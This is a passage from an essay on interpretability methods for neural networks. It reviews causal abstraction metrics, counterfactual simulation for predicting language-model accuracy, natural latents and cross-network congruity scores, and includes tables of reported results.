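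Purposes can also determine how much detail a variable should keep. In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, Kinney and Watson argue that merging states exactly when they have the same effect sometimes keeps distinctions that do not matter in practice and sometimes discards ones that do. If two doses of a drug cure 61% and 62% of patients, this rule keeps them apart, although a doctor might treat them as the same. If two drugs cure the same share of patients but one costs ten times as much, the rule merges them, although anyone who has to pay would want to keep them apart. Their version of the method accounts for such differences by using expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.

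Without such a standard, interventions do not determine how detailed a model should be. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that Woodward's earlier theory of explanation either cannot favour high-level explanations over low-level ones or favours them too strongly. Tests of abstraction have a similar problem, since both the full network and a model of only its inputs and outputs pass them.

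The choice of high-level variables need not depend entirely on our purposes, however. Chalupka and colleagues prove that once we have fixed the low-level causes and effects, there is one pair of high-level variables, a cause and an effect, that keeps all the causal information and nothing else. They call these the fundamental variables, and experiments determine which distinctions these variables keep. Any coarser variables lose some of the causal information, and we use them when our purpose lets us ignore what they lose.

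This reply works best when we can state the purpose precisely. An engineer who wants to stop a network from giving one kind of wrong answer has a target and can compare how serious different mistakes are. A biologist who wants to learn something new from a protein-folding network does not know in advance which distinctions will be useful. The advice to choose the variables that serve your purpose therefore gives the biologist little guidance, and the result will depend more on the general assumptions built into the search.

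### Finding agents among given variables

*Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, presents a method that discovers agents but takes the variables as given. It defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A mouse that turns left to reach cheese is an agent if it would learn to turn right when turning right led to the cheese. A ball that rolls left is not an agent, because it would roll left wherever that led.

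A researcher looks for agents by intervening on the rules that connect the variables, as well as on the variables themselves. In the mouse example, the variables might be the direction the mouse turns, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. If changing the rule that links direction to location also changes the rule by which the mouse picks a direction, the direction is a decision. The researcher does not have to assume in advance that the mouse is an agent or that it controls particular variables, and the experiments could show that there is no agent.

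But someone has already divided the scene into a direction, a location and a reward. With a variable for each muscle in the mouse's legs, or a single variable for the mouse and the cheese together, the same experiments might not reveal a decision. The problem is harder in a neural network, where nobody has made such a division. The LessWrong post *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* considers a hypothetical case in which the algorithm requires a measurement of how changing a variable A affects another variable W. Running that experiment on a large network requires knowing which weights to edit and how, which the algorithm does not specify.

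## Checks that reduce dependence on the chosen candidate space

A search can return only a model from its candidate space, and it scores each model on inputs that a researcher chose. The relocation argument is right that these choices shape the result, but researchers can test the result against evidence the search didn't use, such as new kinds of input, systems with a known algorithm, and other modellers' variables.

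### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

On inputs with X4 = 0, swaps in the hand-built network can't distinguish the three-gate model from the rival that stores X3. The rival fails when we copy h3 and h4 from new inputs with X4 = 1 into runs on the old inputs, as in the worked test with the base 1, 1, 1, 0.

The three-gate model is right on every swap from a new source into an old base, while the rival is wrong on all of them. Swaps among the new inputs alone would not have distinguished the two models, because X4 is fixed in those inputs too.

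Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used swaps of this kind to predict when the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly, a method they call counterfactual simulation. They first used DAS to locate a variable on familiar prompts. For each new prompt, they copied the variable's value into several prompts that Llama had already answered correctly and checked how often the output changed as the high-level model predicted. If it usually did, they predicted that Llama's answer to the new prompt was correct.

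For example, when the task is to name who receives a gift, the variable records whether the recipient was mentioned first or second. If Llama picks the first person in a new prompt, copying the variable from that prompt into the old prompts should make Llama pick the first person there too.

The researchers changed the prompts for five tasks in ten ways that lowered Llama's accuracy without changing the task. They compared counterfactual simulation with Llama's confidence in its own output, and with a probe trained to recognise wrong answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. The table shows one change for each task. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Each cell gives the score on familiar prompts, then on changed ones.

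| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency symbol | 0.79, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.63 | 0.91, 0.86 |
| Recipient of a gift, Chinese names | 0.94, 0.77 | 0.82, 0.61 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Country of a city, all examples from one country | 0.80, 0.69 | 0.90, 0.86 | 0.91, 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting extra option | 0.81, 0.77 | 0.80, 0.69 | 0.79, 0.81 |
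| Pretending not to know Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.68, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.65 | 0.92, 0.77 |

The probe often did very well on familiar prompts and then failed on changed ones. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. However, counterfactual simulation needed a rule for extracting the answer from Llama's output. When the researchers compared the first tokens of the output instead, the score for the new currency symbol fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

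These results are evidence that the variables aren't just accidents of the prompts used to find them. But the researchers took one high-level model for each task from earlier papers, so they didn't test whether a rival would have predicted just as well. A very incomplete model can also succeed. The one for multiple-choice questions includes only the position of the chosen option, and nothing about the algebra or law in the questions.

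Prediction can still distinguish hypotheses that IIA does not. Locations with higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some locations in early layers had high IIA but predicted poorly, probably because Llama computes those values easily whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the better predictor when two locations have similar IIA. We could choose between two high-level models in the same way, although someone would still have to decide which prompt changes should leave the algorithm unchanged.

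### Systems with known answers

A good score is convincing only if wrong models rarely achieve it. To find out how often they do, researchers need systems whose right model they already know, such as the transformers in HYVE's benchmark. Gupta and colleagues trained these transformers and also used them to compare ways of finding circuits. ACDC recovered the true circuits much better than subnetwork probing, an older method, and about as well as a gradient-based method. These transformers hold their variables in whole components such as attention heads, so testing methods like DAS would require networks trained to hold variables in subspaces.

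In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty metrics. They assembled ten systems with accepted high-level explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a 1970s microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they wrote out the correct high-level model and alignment, then made broken versions. They checked which metrics gave low errors for the correct versions and high errors for the broken ones.

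Metrics that compare only outputs, sensitivity to inputs or the information in internal states did not separate the two reliably. Metrics based on interventions did best, particularly the causal abstraction error (CAE), which the researchers introduced. To compute it, they intervene on both models, translate the low-level result into high-level terms, and average the difference over many interventions. Unlike with IIA, they can set variables to values that no input produces and compare intermediate variables as well as outputs. They also disturb the parts that the explanation leaves out, to check that they have no effect.

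Six small test cases show the differences. In each one, the false model either fits ordinary observations perfectly or fails only under particular interventions.

| Error in the false model | IIA | CAE, omitted parts left alone | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a resource that affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Omits a backup route to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
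| Computes an intermediate variable wrongly, then compensates | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Says M causes Y when X causes both | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Mishandles a value of M that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Says X causes Y directly when it acts through M | Missed | Detected | Detected |

Two IIA results are puzzling. In the last case, copying M from another input changes Y in the system but not in the false model, so an ordinary interchange intervention on M should reveal the error. In the case above it, no source input can supply the value that the false model mishandles, so such interventions should miss the error. These two results may reflect how the researchers implemented IIA.

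The model with the compensating error is wrong only under a fixed reading rule. The system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the model has M = 3x and then Z = (2/3)M + 3. If we read M as 1.5 times m, the model matches the system exactly. A researcher who is also looking for the reading rule therefore has no reason to reject the model.

Allowing values that never occur can also lead CAE to reject a good model. In the hand-built network, the reading rule as worded lets us set B1 to True by making h1 and h2 both 1 instead of both 0. No input produces this state, and it always gives the wrong answer. If we set B1 to True half of the time and False the other half, and choose randomly between the two matching settings of the neurons, a quarter of the interventions fail, even though the three-gate model has an IIA of 100%. This error of 0.25 is well above 0.15, the minimum error that Méloux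 and colleagues want a metric to give an invalid explanation. We can exclude that state, but this is again a choice about which interventions count.

The evidence for disturbing omitted parts also comes from only some of the systems, because most of the correct explanations leave nothing out. Among the main systems, only the logic circuit and the gene network had omitted parts to disturb.

About 30 random interventions were enough to detect most of the errors, but rare errors need more. If an explanation is wrong for 1% of interventions, we need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE doesn't prevent a sufficiently contrived alignment map from passing the test.

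Comparisons with untrained networks help with that problem, as the Pythia experiments showed. A fair baseline for a search repeats the entire search on the untrained network rather than only retesting the winner. If each of 1,000 wrong candidates has a 1% chance of scoring well by luck, about ten of them will. If the best candidate from the trained network scores no better than the best from the untrained one, the result gives no evidence that the network learned the algorithm. But a candidate that clearly beats the baseline may still be a wrong model that resembles the right one.

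### Variables that different modellers share

If two people described the same system separately and arrived at the same variable, we would have some reason to think that it was not just a personal choice. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one modeller can be sure that another's variables contain theirs. They consider two modellers who make the same predictions about two observations, X1 and X2, but explain them with different unobserved, or latent, variables. A latent variable Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

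- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, X1 tells us nothing more about X2. In symbols, P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) P(X2 | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from either observation alone. In symbols, Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

For example, two people watch the same coin toss, and each then rolls a die in private. X1 is everything the first person sees, and X2 is everything the second sees. The result of the coin toss is a natural latent because both people know it and it is the only connection between their observations.

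Suppose another modeller uses two different variables, E and S. E is True if the first die is even, and S is True if either the coin is heads or E is True, but not both. Together, S and E also explain the connection between the two observations. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent variables that explain this connection determine every natural latent. Here, S and E determine the coin, which is heads exactly when one of them is True and the other is False.

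This is because everything X1 and X2 have in common must pass through the mediating variables, and the coin is part of what they have in common, since each observation reveals it. Conversely, natural latents are the only mediating variables with this guarantee. The other modeller could use X1 as the latent variable, because X1 and X2 are independent once X1 is known. For Λ to be translatable from that description, X1 must determine Λ, and by the same argument so must X2.

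The two descriptions are related in the same way as the three-gate model and its rival with D1 and D2. But here the conditions favour the coin over S, because the second person cannot work out S. This preference depends on how we divided the observations, not on which description is shorter in a particular language. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both modellers accept the same division.

The theorem also has an approximate version. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. From the second batch, we can nearly always tell whether most flips in the first were heads, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The flips are independent once we know the bias, so the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first batch.

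An intermediate variable in a network need not satisfy either condition. If we treat h1 and h2 as the two observations, neither determines B1. When h1 is 0, the first pair matches in two of three cases and differs in the third. Mediation also fails, because exactly one of the neurons is active when the pair differs. B1 is still an exact high-level variable of this network. When a network computes a variable once by combining several neurons, we should not expect to be able to read that variable from each neuron alone.

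Choosing two successive layers as the observations does not help much. If the first layer determines the second, the entire state of the second layer is a natural latent, because we can compute it from either layer and it accounts for everything they share. Every other natural latent is a re-coding of it, so the conditions give us no simpler description. The conditions are more useful for parts of a system that share only a little information, such as distant regions of a gas that share a temperature.

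The guarantee also requires the modellers to make the same predictions. The LessWrong post *natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* reports that it can fail if their predictions match only approximately. Suppose two people predict a pair of messages, each a million random bits long. One is almost certain that the second message copies the first, and the other is almost certain that the messages are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions are at most 50 bits apart. But the first person has an almost exact natural latent containing a million bits of information, while the second has one containing none.

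People and networks agree at best approximately. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds that even if a network predicts text or images much as people do, there may in principle be no faithful translation between their internal concepts. A natural latent in the data is therefore a candidate for what a network represents, and we need interventions to find out whether the network uses it. Wentworth and Lorell expect, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that systems with limited capacity will often represent natural latents.

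### Comparing networks without a stated model

We can sometimes ask whether two networks use the same algorithm before we know what it is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all of those networks, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They alter components of each network that do not affect its performance on the task, and assume that the resulting variants still use the same algorithm.

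They then compare internal representations. Two networks are close if a linear function can predict the activations of each from those of the other. In each round, they check whether a variant of the first network is at least as close to the first network as the second network is, and do the same with the roles reversed. If f1 and f2 are the shares of rounds in which the variant is at least as close, the score, called congruity, is

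congruity = 1 − |f1 + f2 − 1|.

If both networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer about half the time, so f1 and f2 are both about 0.5 and congruity is about 1. If the variant is always closer, congruity is 0. But f1 = 1 and f2 = 0 also give a congruity of 1, even though the result in each direction is then completely predictable. This could happen if one network's variants are all very similar and the other's vary widely, so f1 and f2 are worth examining separately.

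Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting. They then used Gupta and colleagues' method to train 100 networks of different sizes to follow each program. Congruity was high for networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score seems to reflect broad similarities between algorithms as well as exact matches.

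The second test used language models that predict who receives a gift. Earlier researchers had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 share one circuit, and that Pythia models of different sizes share another. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This gives some support for studying a small model in place of a large one, such as Pythia-160M in place of Pythia-2.8B. However, models in the same family also have similar training and architecture, which could make their representations similar even without a shared circuit. Two pairs from different families also had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva cannot firmly explain.

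Congruity between two tasks in GPT-2, identifying parts of speech and predicting the next token, was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which fits the idea that predicting these tokens depends mostly on grammar. Nobody knows the right answer for this comparison, so the result is a hypothesis to investigate, not a test of the method.

Congruity doesn't require writing down candidate models, but it depends on comparing networks linearly. Two networks that used the same algorithm could appear different if one stored its variables along a curve. Sun and Toneva chose linear functions partly because of evidence that language models store many concepts linearly, and their framework allows richer functions. But a sufficiently flexible function could make networks with different algorithms look alike, much as a flexible alignment map can make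 an algorithm fit an untrained network.

The researcher's choice of alterations also determines how detailed the comparison is. If we count every change that preserves the answers as harmless, networks that sort and networks that count would be variants of each other, and we would no longer be comparing algorithms. If we allow only tiny changes to the weights, two copies of the same sorting algorithm might look different. We also can't tell from a high congruity what the shared algorithm is.

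### When every candidate is wrong

Some of these checks can only rank the candidates we already have. If two models have the same IIA, choosing the one that predicts better still limits us to those two. A benchmark has the same limit if its correct answer is always in the candidate space, because it never tests whether the search can report that nothing fits. Researchers could test this by training a network to use a variable that the search cannot express. If the search still returned a confident answer, we would have less reason to trust its answers elsewhere. This would reveal a fault in the search, but it would not show that the candidate space was wrong for another network.

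Tests on new inputs can give evidence against a whole candidate space if every model in it fails to predict the network's behavior on those inputs. CAE can also give such evidence if every model has a large error. In both cases, we would first have to rule out a bad alignment, for example by checking that the same procedure finds variables we planted in a similar network.

Congruity could reveal that a space is too coarse. If a search returned the same model for a network that sorts and one that counts, and congruity between the two networks was close to 0, the space would probably lack the variables that distinguish them. Natural latents provide a similar test where they exist. If a search returns variables that should explain everything two parts of a system share, but those variables do not determine a known natural latent, the explanation is incomplete. An untrained network can reveal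 the opposite problem, where the space and the set of maps are so permissive that some model always fits.
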